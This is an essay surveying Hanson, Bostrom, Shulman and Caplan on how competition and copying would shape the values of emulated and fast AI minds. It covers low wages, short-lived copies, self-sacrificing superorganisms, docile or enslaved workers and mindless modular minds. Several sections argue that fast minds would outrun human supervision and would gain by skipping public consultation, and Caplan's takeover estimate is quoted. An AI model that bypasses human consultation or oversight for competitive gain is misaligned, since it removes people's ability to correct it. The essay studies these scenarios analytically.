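# Selection pressures on the values of accelerated and emulated minds

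## What are emulated and accelerated minds, and how could selection act on their values?

An accelerated mind is any mind that thinks much faster than a biological human. It could be an AI system or an emulation (an "em" for short), which is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but economists and philosophers have written about societies of emulations since the 1990s. Much of that writing is about the risk that, because software is easy to copy, the values that become common among software minds will be the ones that help a mind multiply, whether or not anyone would choose them.

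Suppose a research team of emulations runs at 1,000 times human speed. On Monday morning it faces a decision that it thinks the public should make, so it asks the public. Even if the public replies by Tuesday morning, the team has waited 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. That is long enough for its members to learn a new field and for some of them to forget why they cared about the answer. If the team stopped work while it waited, an equally fast rival that never asked would now be 1,000 days of work ahead.

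Subjective time is time as the fast mind experiences it, and calendar time is time measured by outside clocks. A mind's speed factor is the subjective time it experiences per unit of calendar time, so this team has a speed factor of 1,000. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects roughly that speed to be typical in an economy run by emulations.

### How a mind runs as software

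*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Researchers would learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, or a cluster of cells) responds to its inputs. They would then scan a brain, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole model. They would not need to know how thinking works. The emulation would have the scanned person's motives and habits, so an emulation society would start with human values.

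Once the model runs, its operators can do things to it that nobody can do to a brain. They can copy its current state to a second machine while the original keeps running. Both minds then share the same memories up to that moment and diverge afterward. Operators can also save its state as a backup, which emulations in Hanson's book can afford to do every five subjective minutes. They can pause it, and it will notice no gap when it resumes. They can change its speed by running it on more or less hardware.

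Each subjective second takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so the cost of running a mind rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson's essay assumed 10^15 instructions per second for a mind at ordinary speed, so a mind at 1,000 times that speed needs 10^18. Because the brain works in parallel, an operator can get the extra computation by adding processors and having each one simulate fewer cells. Hanson thinks cost probably stays proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed up to a million times it. A subjective year therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range. The research team could save most of its computing bill by pausing on Monday, but its rival could keep working that day.

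### Three conditions for selection

Selection occurs when some values become more common because people copy, fund or run the minds that hold them more than other minds. It needs variation (minds differ in their values), transmission (a copy has the values of the mind it came from) and unequal copying, funding or running that depends on those values.

Variation is the easiest condition to meet, since people already differ. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considers it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to get ahead. New variation would also keep arising, because even if engineers nearly eliminated copying errors by checking each copy against its original, a mind that learns and grows can still develop a different character. Bostrom thinks that preventing this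 might require a society that bans experimentation altogether.

Emulations differ from humans most in how they pass on their traits. Children get half of each parent's genes and an upbringing they may reject, while a copy has everything its original had, including its opinions. A copy also needs no childhood, so the population can grow as fast as factories can build hardware and somebody can pay for it. Bostrom estimates that it could double in days or less. Hanson thinks the human world currently changes too fast for the evolution of values to keep up, and that copying on this scale would let it catch up again.

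Hanson illustrates unequal copying with an emulated contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan, pay for its hardware and still find life worth living. The same reasoning supports making more copies until the supply of contract lawyers pushes the wage down to the lowest she will accept. By then, even if only a few people reason as she does, lawyers who insist on higher pay have lost their jobs and her copies make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

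The example has limits. A thousand copies of one person may do badly in trades that need a variety of ideas, and Hanson's conclusion holds only if nobody forcibly prevents the copying. Of the three conditions, unequal copying is the easiest to change politically. Governments could tax or ration copying, and Bostrom makes the general point that laws and institutions help determine which types are "fit".

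### Selection and value drift

Value drift is a change in values within a mind or a lineage, whether or not it brings any competitive advantage. It's easy to confuse with selection because both can lead to the same number of minds holding a given value.

Suppose there are 100 minds, of which 90 check big decisions with the public and 10 don't. Funders then pay for enough copies to double the checkers and quadruple the non-checkers, giving 180 checkers and 40 non-checkers. The non-checkers' share has risen from 10 percent to 18 percent through selection alone, since no one has changed their mind. Now suppose instead that funders double both groups, giving 180 checkers and 20 non-checkers, but 20 of the checkers grow tired of asking and stop. The non-checkers' share rises to 20 percent, entirely because of drift.

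Drift and selection call for different remedies. Operators can counter drift by returning to a saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes copies that consent to deletion after a limited time, so that a fresh copy of the same saved mind replaces each one before its values can drift. Resetting doesn't change who pays for copies, however. It may even strengthen selection, since Shulman expects lineages that accept this treatment to outcompete those that refuse.

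Much value drift presumably comes from experience, which accumulates in subjective time. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through ten years in less than four days. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a 2025 discussion thread, one commenter was fairly sure that their values had changed over the previous ten years, and so expected a much faster copy to diverge quickly. Someone replied that people usually endorse the way their values have changed, and that adults are fairly stable. The commenter answered that we naturally approve of the change because we judge it by the values it left us with. I find that answer hard to fault when anyone else is relying on the mind.

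According to *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, an undated post on Hanson's blog, digital minds would probably drift at about the same rate as we do relative to the speed of their economy, but they would face far stronger selection. Because their economy would run faster than ours, both drift and selection would look very fast to ordinary people living in calendar time.

Drift also supplies variation for selection to act on. In Hanson's essay, the most extreme of the early uploads take over first, and after that values can evolve only as fast as they drift with age or change under hard circumstances. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* uses "value drift" for a different hazard, in which engineers produce a mind whose values are distorted from the start, perhaps because they modelled the deeper brain structures badly. This could happen even to a mind with no rivals.

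### Natural selection and deliberate choice

Employers, lenders and owners could also select for values on purpose, unlike in the story of the contract lawyer, where nobody set out to favour people who accept low wages. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay their loans, and he thinks this would be faster than blind evolution. Shulman describes a process closer to breeding, in which thousands or millions of copies go through different kinds of training, the best performers become the template for the next generation, and the rest are deleted. Owners could test loyalty the same way, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software.

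Deliberate human choices account for most of the selection on today's AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the main selection pressure as gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's parameters step by step towards a better score. Developers and users add another pressure by discarding weak models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI, unlike living things, has not been shaped by natural selection to survive and reproduce, and that the pressure on it comes from users' demands instead.

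If so, owners can select for the values they want, and they might want minds that consult. An owner could test researchers for the habit and copy only those who have it. But owners have competitors too, so they can protect a value this way only as long as they can withstand any competitive disadvantage it brings. Bostrom argues that a local power that steers its own population away from maximum productivity will lose ground to powers that don't, so that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

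### From 1994 to 2026

In 1994, Hanson was fairly optimistic about this. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, and he recommended accepting uploads and integrating them into ordinary society. Ten years later, Bostrom considered what the same mechanism might destroy. He concluded that if the default path was bad, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could avoid it.

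Shulman contributed an analysis of groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He presented the argument at Oxford in January 2010 in a seminar called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Hanson answered with a long blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, and later set out his own view in a book.

By 2025 people were discussing fast emulations as a way to make AI safe. The forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raises the possibility of alignment research at 100 times the present speed. It also admits that an emulation would tend to drift from its original without countermeasures, and that running one 10,000 times faster than everything else could drive it insane. A critic in the comments imagined one company that uses only faithful uploads and another that redesigns minds from the ground up for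 intelligence, and asked which would win. The post's author hoped that regulation, or a head start for the careful company, would settle it.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), which argues for raising human intelligence, warns that a minority with sole access to an empowering technology "might start morally deviating". That could happen without any competition. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists decisions that rapid AI progress would force on the world in a short time, including decisions about the rights of digital beings. A public that runs slower than its researchers might face a long queue of questions from them.

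### Three separate claims

The worry about competition among fast minds contains three claims, and the support for them is uneven.

Bostrom says we can't rule out that "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" will maximise fitness, but he doesn't forecast it. Hanson does, and he expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

Hanson's work contains part of the claim that competition favours minds which tolerate isolation from humanity, because he describes the isolation. At a speed factor of 1,000, emulations have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag, cities may divide into districts by speed, and ordinary humans live at the margins. In a 1994 essay, he asks would-be uploads how much they value life "when it is hard and alien". The rest of the claim, that people who can't bear such a life would leave fewer copies,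 is a short inference from this. This selection probably wouldn't apply at the start, because the first emulations would work alongside ordinary people, and Hanson doubts that great speed would then be worth its cost.

Of the three claims, the claim that competition favours minds which skip consultation relies most on inference. Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman don't make it in these works. It combines Bostrom's argument that whatever lowers productivity loses out in competition with the arithmetic of the question sent on Monday. It doesn't follow from the other two claims, because a lawyer who works twelve hours a day and never meets a human may still have human clients and wait for their instructions.

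The inference also assumes that asking gives a mind no advantage over its rivals. The nearest formal treatment, Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), models AI lineages that either spend some of their resources on serving humans or put everything into their own replication. If the service merely makes humanity better off, every lineage shares the benefit, but only the helpful ones give up resources to provide it. But copies that share software and hardware can all fail together, and humans may then choose to restore the lineages that helped them. Selection can therefore favour helping as a kind of insurance. It could favour consultation in the same way, if the public noticed which minds asked and rewarded them for it. In the model, the advantage depends on humans identifying the helpful lineages accurately, and it can disappear once the lineages can restore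 themselves.

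## Which people would be copied most in an economy of emulations?

A contract lawyer who keeps agreeing to more copies of herself drives down wages in her profession. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to almost every job. He concludes that copies of about a thousand people would earn most of the wages, and he describes at length what those people would be like.

Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers understand emulated brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. It also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which leaves plenty of work for human-like minds.

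Hanson's assumption that AI would progress slowly now looks wrong. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that AI researchers typically told him their subfields had come five to ten percent of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away, but AI has progressed much faster. His predictions about personality depend on slow progress because they assume that the workers are copies of particular people, but his argument about wages doesn't, since any worker that is cheap to copy would have the same effect.

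The assumption about redesign is also open to doubt. A commenter under *My Caplan Turing Test*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that researchers could try a change on a running emulation, see what it did, undo it and try another. If that worked well, employers would soon engineer minds instead of choosing which people to copy.

### Why wages fall

Employers have as much reason to make copies as the lawyer had. A firm that wants another first-rate engineer today has to outbid the engineer's current employer. In an economy of emulations, the firm and its rivals could keep copying the engineers they already have until another copy would barely pay for itself.

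Hanson thinks that by the time about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities that keep a mind running. If those cost $1,000 for a subjective year, almost every worker would earn at most about $4,000 for that year. The number of competitors matters because a handful of copied people could agree to keep wages high.

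Most workers this poor would live and work in comfortable virtual realities, so they needn't go hungry or live in squalor, but they could afford little time off.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson described two possible floors on wages. One is the wage below which hardly any capable emulation would think a copy's life worth living. The other is subsistence, the wage that just covers a worker's living costs. He expected selection to erode the first floor, which depends on people's values.

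He expected that, over many rounds of copying, the advantage would go to lineages that earn the best long-term return on what they spend, whether on copies, new skills or leisure. He didn't expect these to be the poorest possible workers or the keenest to multiply. Emulations who make copies simply because they like having lots of them would be numerous for a while and then lose ground. Leisure could survive wherever it makes people more productive, but other leisure would disappear.

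### The most productive thousand

Once a company can copy the best accountant in the world, it has little reason to hire the ten-thousandth best. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that even if ten billion people were available for scanning, employers would want only the few hundred most productive. In the economy his book describes, most wages go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies descended from one scanned person. In the *Introduction*, he compares clan members to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state.

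Timing would also affect who gets copied. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects companies to scan people at the peak of their careers before they turn to younger people who can learn more. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that if scanning costs far more than copying, the first few dozen emulations, who might be very good but not the best, could build up such a lead in experience that billions of their copies would fill almost every kind of job.

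Hanson infers the traits of the winning clans from research on which traits correlate with productivity at work today. He expects them to be smart, conscientious, gritty, agreeable and extraverted, and not very neurotic. He also expects them to be married and religious more often, and to get up early. These correlations come from ordinary employees and may not hold among the best one in ten million. Some of the traits may also be effects of productivity rather than causes, since a successful career probably makes it easier to marry.

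The list doesn't describe ruthless people. The *Introduction* also describes emulations as more honest and law-abiding than people today. Each clan is legally liable for what its members do, so clans police their members to protect their reputations. Conscientious, agreeable people might well be more inclined than most to ask before acting. But a clan's reputation would matter mainly with employers and other clans, most of which would also run fast.

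### Long hours and short lives

Hanson's twelve-hour working day applies to emulations who live on from one day to the next, but spurs would do most of the work. A spur is a copy that a worker splits off to do one short task, often about a subjective hour long. It then ends or retires to a much slower speed.

Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving presumably comes from avoiding rest, since a continuing worker needs hardware while sleeping and relaxing, whereas a spur starts fresh and stops before it tires. Somebody who works eight to twelve hours a day costs two to three times as much per working hour as somebody who only works. The original never learns what the spur learned, so spurs suit tasks that don't teach much.

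Hanson thinks the successful clans would see ending a spur, or short-lived copy, as choosing not to remember an afternoon. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* saw a huge potential source of conflict, because every spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. Hanson argued in 1994 that people who can't bear the idea of ending copies would turn down profitable chances to copy themselves, while people who shrug it off would take them. That explains why tolerant people would become common, but a mind that agreed to the plan could still change its mind hours later.

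Spurs also qualify the claim that competition favours minds that work without pause. At any moment most emulations would be spurs with only their task ahead of them, yet most would remember plenty of recent leisure. An emulation would only have to be willing to make copies that do nothing but work, even if it didn't want a life of unbroken work itself. At a speed factor of 1,000, a spur with an hour's task exists for 3.6 seconds of calendar time. It couldn't wait for a human to answer a question, so its longer-lived original would have to ask instead.

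### Why a thousand times human speed?

Hanson derives the typical speed of emulations from his estimate of economic growth. He thinks an emulated economy would double in a few weeks to a month, and he uses a month for most of the book. If emulations ran too slowly, their jobs would change before their careers were over. At 1,000 times human speed, one month contains about 83 subjective years, long enough for a whole career between doublings. Managers and programmers would run faster still.

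He gives two arguments for the growth rate. The first is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, so the economy could grow as fast as factories can duplicate themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second argument is that growth has sped up sharply before. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and another jump of that size would bring the doubling time to weeks or months.

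Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a 2016 review for Econlib, an economics website. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce resources, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that similar obstacles must have delayed farming and industry before eventually giving way. He added that a city that cleared such obstacles early might dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling requires clearing a series of bottlenecks that come faster and faster, which is much harder than clearing some.

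Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Caplan's confidence comes mostly from a general suspicion of huge predictions. Their disagreement affects how soon people are copied more than which people are copied. Wages fall whenever copies multiply faster than the demand for their work, even if the economy takes a decade to double. But with slower growth, emulations would have less reason to run at 1,000 times human speed, and people who aren't emulations would have more time to notice what was happening.

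### Company without the rest of humanity

Hanson's book suggests that successful emulations would be sociable, and he lists extraversion among the favoured traits. In markets for common kinds of labour, employers would copy whole teams at once. Team members would work together, spend most of their free time together and retire or end together, and the team would almost never break up. Hanson thinks employers would prefer this arrangement because it keeps productivity predictable. In more specialised work, colleagues would coordinate less about when to make copies and when to retire. In 1994, Hanson thought that an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

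Software developers come closest to working in isolation in the book, though even they may work in small teams. Hanson suggests that a very fast developer or team might spend a subjective lifetime building a single system, a situation close to that of an accelerated research team.

The emulations would be distant from everyone outside their team. Newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, which could become distinctive enough to make advice based on other copies' lives less useful. Minds running at different speeds would also drift into different cultures. Hanson thinks ordinary humans would be at the margins and receive gratitude but not respect.

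In a shorter Econlib (2016) post, Caplan wrote that emulations with normal human psychology would form a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, and that "plausibly genocidal" conflict might follow. His longer review had calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance per human year would be about 40 percent, which corresponds to roughly 100 generations in a year. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how a risk that seems small on the timescale of fast minds can be enormous on that of slow ones. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope of peace, not a guarantee.

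Selection might favour people who can do without the wider world as long as they have their friends. Twenty colleagues who enjoy one another's company could go a subjective decade without hearing from anyone else and not feel lonely. That may make their separation from the wider world harder to correct, since loneliness would give them a reason to contact people outside the group.

### Would employers prefer docile workers?

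Caplan also objected to Hanson's account of who would be copied. In his Econlib review, he asked why employers who can pick anyone wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they can find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, most of what Hanson says about emulations' marriages, religion and friendships would be wrong.

Caplan (2016) later argued that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would choose whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. Copying would remove that ignorance, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved and then punish any other copy that achieved less. Human control would last because owners would have bred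 the workers for docility. Caplan expected that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He also doubted that they would be conscious, so he considered this a great outcome for humanity.

Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and he challenged Caplan to name workers who were. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners save the cost of frightening them. Hanson answered, in an addition to *My Caplan Turing Test*, that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. He thought that either frequent rebellions or extreme docility would put slaves at a big disadvantage to free workers.

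Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about whether the threat of pain motivates workers. Hanson thought that threats work for routine physical labour but do little for people who need to be creative or take initiative. Caplan replied that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. This is a counterexample to Hanson's view, but it's a single project with a well-defined goal that other scientists had already reached.

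The best reply to Caplan came from Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented below Caplan's five steps. He wrote that owners would know their workers' abilities only if the tasks stayed much the same over long stretches of subjective time. An owner who checked once a day would see ordinary workers about once every three or four years of the workers' time, and top managers would do something like millennia of work between checks. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one that left its managers alone.

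This is encouraging for people worried about slavery, but the same gap between checks that prevents slavery also prevents slow humans from supervising fast minds.

### The economics of owning an emulation

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery. He distinguished owners who controlled everything and relied on pain, as on galleys and in mines, from owners who left enslaved people some discretion and income. Discretion was more common in complex jobs, where motivation matters, and he expected most emulations to have complex jobs. He noted that personality researchers link docility both to neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and to agreeableness, which tends to raise it. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick and that some of its historical statements were wrong, so the review is weak evidence.

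Two of Hanson's reasons for doubting that emulations would be enslaved don't depend on the history. The first emulations would be successful people who volunteered for a scan that destroyed their brains, and they would be unlikely to volunteer if they expected to be enslaved. And if wages barely exceed the cost of running an emulation, an owner gains almost nothing by withholding them.

Both points have gaps. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job in which slavery was profitable, even if all the other volunteers had refused. He also estimates that wages could be as high as four times running costs. At that level, an owner who took the whole wage would keep three quarters of it after paying those costs. Whether emulations were enslaved would therefore probably depend more on the law than on economics.

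Caplan checked claims from five random pages of Hanson's book and judged the book 80 percent wrong. Hanson did his own count and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of 19 usable claims, or 63 percent. He attributed half of those disagreements to Caplan's view that emulations would be like robots. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson listed conclusions that hold whether or not the workers are docile, including low wages, fast growth, spurs, and training a few copies and then using many.

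That seems right, since a docile worker is as easy to copy as a defiant one, but docility would determine whose wishes the workers carry out. Docile researchers would wait for an answer from the public or stop asking, depending on what their owner told them, so their own values would hardly count.

### How rare are the people employers need?

In 1994 Hanson considered whether investors would reshape emulated minds with the equivalent of drugs or torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. He suspected that they wouldn't need to, because ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough. Predictions of a workforce of zealots assume, by contrast, that employers need workers with very unusual values.

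The basic requirements are fairly mild. People have to think that a copy of them working long hours for a low wage would have a life worth living, but they don't have to love an employer or wish to give their earnings away. Most people in history have been poor and worked hard, and presumably many of them would have said their lives were worth living. In his reply to Caplan on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, equivalent to about twelve hours a day, six days a week. Those men had fewer choices than a billionaire considering a brain scan, so their hours show what people can tolerate but don't tell us what the best candidates would volunteer for.

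A rough calculation shows why it matters so much whether a trait is common or rare. Suppose employers want the 1,000 most productive people out of ten billion, productivity follows a bell curve, and willingness to accept the terms is unrelated to ability. The table shows the ability of the least productive person they would have to take, in standard deviations above the human average.

| Share of people who accept the terms | People to choose from | Ability of the thousandth best |
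|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 billion | 5.2 |
| One in two | 5 billion | 5.1 |
| One in a hundred | 100 million | 4.3 |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 1.3 |

If half of humanity would accept, employers lose almost nothing by ignoring the other half, and the people they copy can otherwise vary as much as humans usually do. If only one person in a million would accept, employers have to settle for workers who are bright but not exceptional, which they would do only if that willingness were worth an enormous amount.

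Hanson also wrote in 1994 that the few uploads with the most extreme values would soon dominate. His measure of wages softens this claim, because he meant wages per unit of work, not per hour. Someone who produces 30 percent more than a zealot and insists on 20 percent more pay still costs less per unit of work. A clan whose tastes require higher pay can therefore still compete if it is productive enough.

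Consulting the public could be one of those tastes. Suppose that half of the most able people would insist on it and half wouldn't. Employers could easily find equally superb researchers in either group, so those who insist would have no extra ability to offset any disadvantage of consulting. If only one person in a hundred insisted, the best of them would be almost a full standard deviation less able than the best of the others.

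## Would competition remove everything except work?

In Hanson's account, employers choose among people who already exist, so the winners keep ordinary human tastes for friendship, marriage and rest. Shulman and Bostrom described how competition could go further. Shulman's winners are copies that don't mind dying, while Bostrom's might never have any fun, and some might not even be conscious.

### What a clan gains if its copies accept deletion

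Shulman calls self-sacrificing groups of copies "superorganisms" and gives several reasons to expect them to outproduce copies that want to go on living.

One reason is that people work much better at some times than at others. An operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can find the moment when it was working best. For each short task, the operator starts a new copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done. For a longer job, one copy first learns what the job requires, and later copies start from a state saved just after it has learned this. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

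In *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a surgeon whose employer returns to the same well-rested copy of her whenever she tires, so she never needs a second night's sleep.

Hanson's spurs already provide much of this one-time gain. Shulman thinks mass experiments on copies matter more because their benefits accumulate. A superorganism could test training methods and also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the mind impaired or ill, so searching for the rare successes would be practical only for a group that could delete its failures. Some discoveries would work only on that particular mind, so rivals could not use them and the superorganism's lead would widen.

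Because deletion also stops values from drifting, copies of one tested mind can rely on one another even where no court would enforce an agreement. Shulman applies this to piracy. If a lineage pays for an expensive improvement and the improved copies multiply freely, they will drive their wages down to subsistence and the lineage won't recover its costs. Patents might help, but the temptation to pirate such valuable workers would be enormous. Members of a superorganism could instead limit how many copies they make and spend the profits on more experiments.

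### How copies that want to live lose their hardware

Suppose hardware for one subjective year rents for $1,000 and ordinary emulations earn just enough to pay for it. A superorganism whose members produce 20 percent more can pay up to $1,200. As it expands, it bids up the rent, and emulations who earn $1,000 and have no savings can no longer pay to keep running. This is how Shulman expects superorganisms to become the majority in an unregulated market. The mechanism depends on wages being very close to subsistence. If workers earned several times their running costs, a 20 percent advantage would let superorganisms grow faster without immediately pricing anyone out.

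A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be far richer and stronger than its neighbours. It might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see a 90 percent chance of death as a disaster, but members of a superorganism would see it as no worse than routine deletion, since the group could replace its losses once it had built new hardware.

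Some people already hold views that would suit them to this life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a person's successor, not a sibling copied from the same ancestor. Training could strengthen the attitude. Even a selfish founder would have a reason to provide that training, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want each of them to care about the other.

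### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, but thought property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of them cheaply. An emulation can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including that it will end when it can no longer earn enough to keep running. Selection would somewhat favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a group. A superorganism would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from stealing from it or enslaving its members, and extending those rights to dealings among its own copies would cost little more.

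This answer works well for the peak-state method, because whoever controls the hardware can, if the law allows it, end a copy on schedule regardless of what the copy feels by then. Contracts are less useful against piracy that courts can't detect, or in a war between powers that no court can restrain.

Hanson's objection about innovation is harder for Shulman to answer. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single saved state therefore loses much of its members' experience. If it picks the copy that is best on average across its tasks, specialists may beat that copy at each one. Saving new states after each period of learning would preserve the experience but also create separate branches, which is how values come to differ.

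He also argued that sharing values takes more effort as groups grow. Values are more uniform within one brain than across a family, and within a firm than across a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and somebody has to find and correct the differences. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. He added that evolution and culture have already fitted people for loyal teamwork, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility. He conceded that workers who do similar jobs would often be copies of one highly trained emulation and so would coordinate a little better.

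The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because no firm or nation has ever been able to copy a loyal employee or inspect a mind for disloyalty. The point about innovation doesn't depend on history. Superorganisms would probably do best at routine work, where a fresh copy loses little by forgetting, and worst at research, which depends more on what people have learned while doing it.

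### Minds assembled from rented parts

Shulman's copies are still whole human minds, but in a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out to those who rent modules.

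Bostrom worries that nobody would be left to benefit. A corporation contains conscious people, but most of us don't think the corporation itself feels anything, and we value it only for what it does for them. If neither the modules nor the systems built from them were conscious, a society could be rich and technologically advanced while containing no one whose welfare mattered. Bostrom calls such a society "A Disneyland with no children" in a later version of the argument, which Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

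The scenario might fail if, for example, a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, because the most efficient bundle of modules may then be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously but sees no good reason to count on it. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't swap parts or exchange large amounts of data directly. Hanson largely avoids the problem by assuming that engineers can't yet take emulated minds apart, so he may be describing an earlier period than Bostrom.

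In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain whole and conscious but work constantly. Humour, love, games, art and friendship become rare or disappear because they no longer help anyone to multiply.

### Why evolution might not preserve play

Bostrom argues that although evolution produced creatures that joke and dance, it may not go on producing them, because humans are currently in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which our inherited preferences no longer maximise the number of our descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Culture can bring people's behaviour back into line with having many descendants. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average according to a 1953 study.

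He thinks modern prosperity depends on this disequilibrium, because average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could multiply faster than any economy grows, so a government that promised every copy a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Even colonising space in every direction at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because the resources gained would grow roughly with the square of time, while the population could grow exponentially.

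People were dancing and joking long before modern birth control, however, so the disequilibrium can't explain these habits. A common explanation is that they are displays of quality that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can bear the handicap of its tail, and wit or music may advertise human qualities in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play and art among uploads. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce without them. Uploads might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor could inspect an uploaded mind directly. Finally, the displays that survived might not be worth having. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of wealth to gain prestige.

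The auditing argument seems especially strong for emulations, since their minds can be inspected, but it matters only if play is mainly a form of advertising.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom uses "outcompeted" in two senses. Minds that enjoy life might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. Or they might keep everything they own and live as well as ever while their rivals take all the new resources. A million such minds would make up half of a population of two million. If the rest of the population then grew to a billion, the original million would make up about 0.1 percent, even though their number hadn't fallen.

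Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives. People who care mainly about those already alive would find it much easier to accept. Bostrom grants that the minority could even benefit, because unfeeling but productive machines might increase total resources enough to leave everyone else with more. But he doubts the arrangement would last. The minority's property would depend on laws that its rivals might come to control, and its values would have to survive indefinitely. Groups that saw themselves losing ground might also give up their leisure early to keep pace.

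### Would the most productive workers enjoy their work?

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), considers how workers in such an economy would feel. People today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence about how emulations would feel, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery and would choose whichever mood was most productive. He doesn't claim to know which mood that would be. It might be joyful eagerness, in which case the economy could be close to paradise, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it made them popular, and employers might have no use for it.

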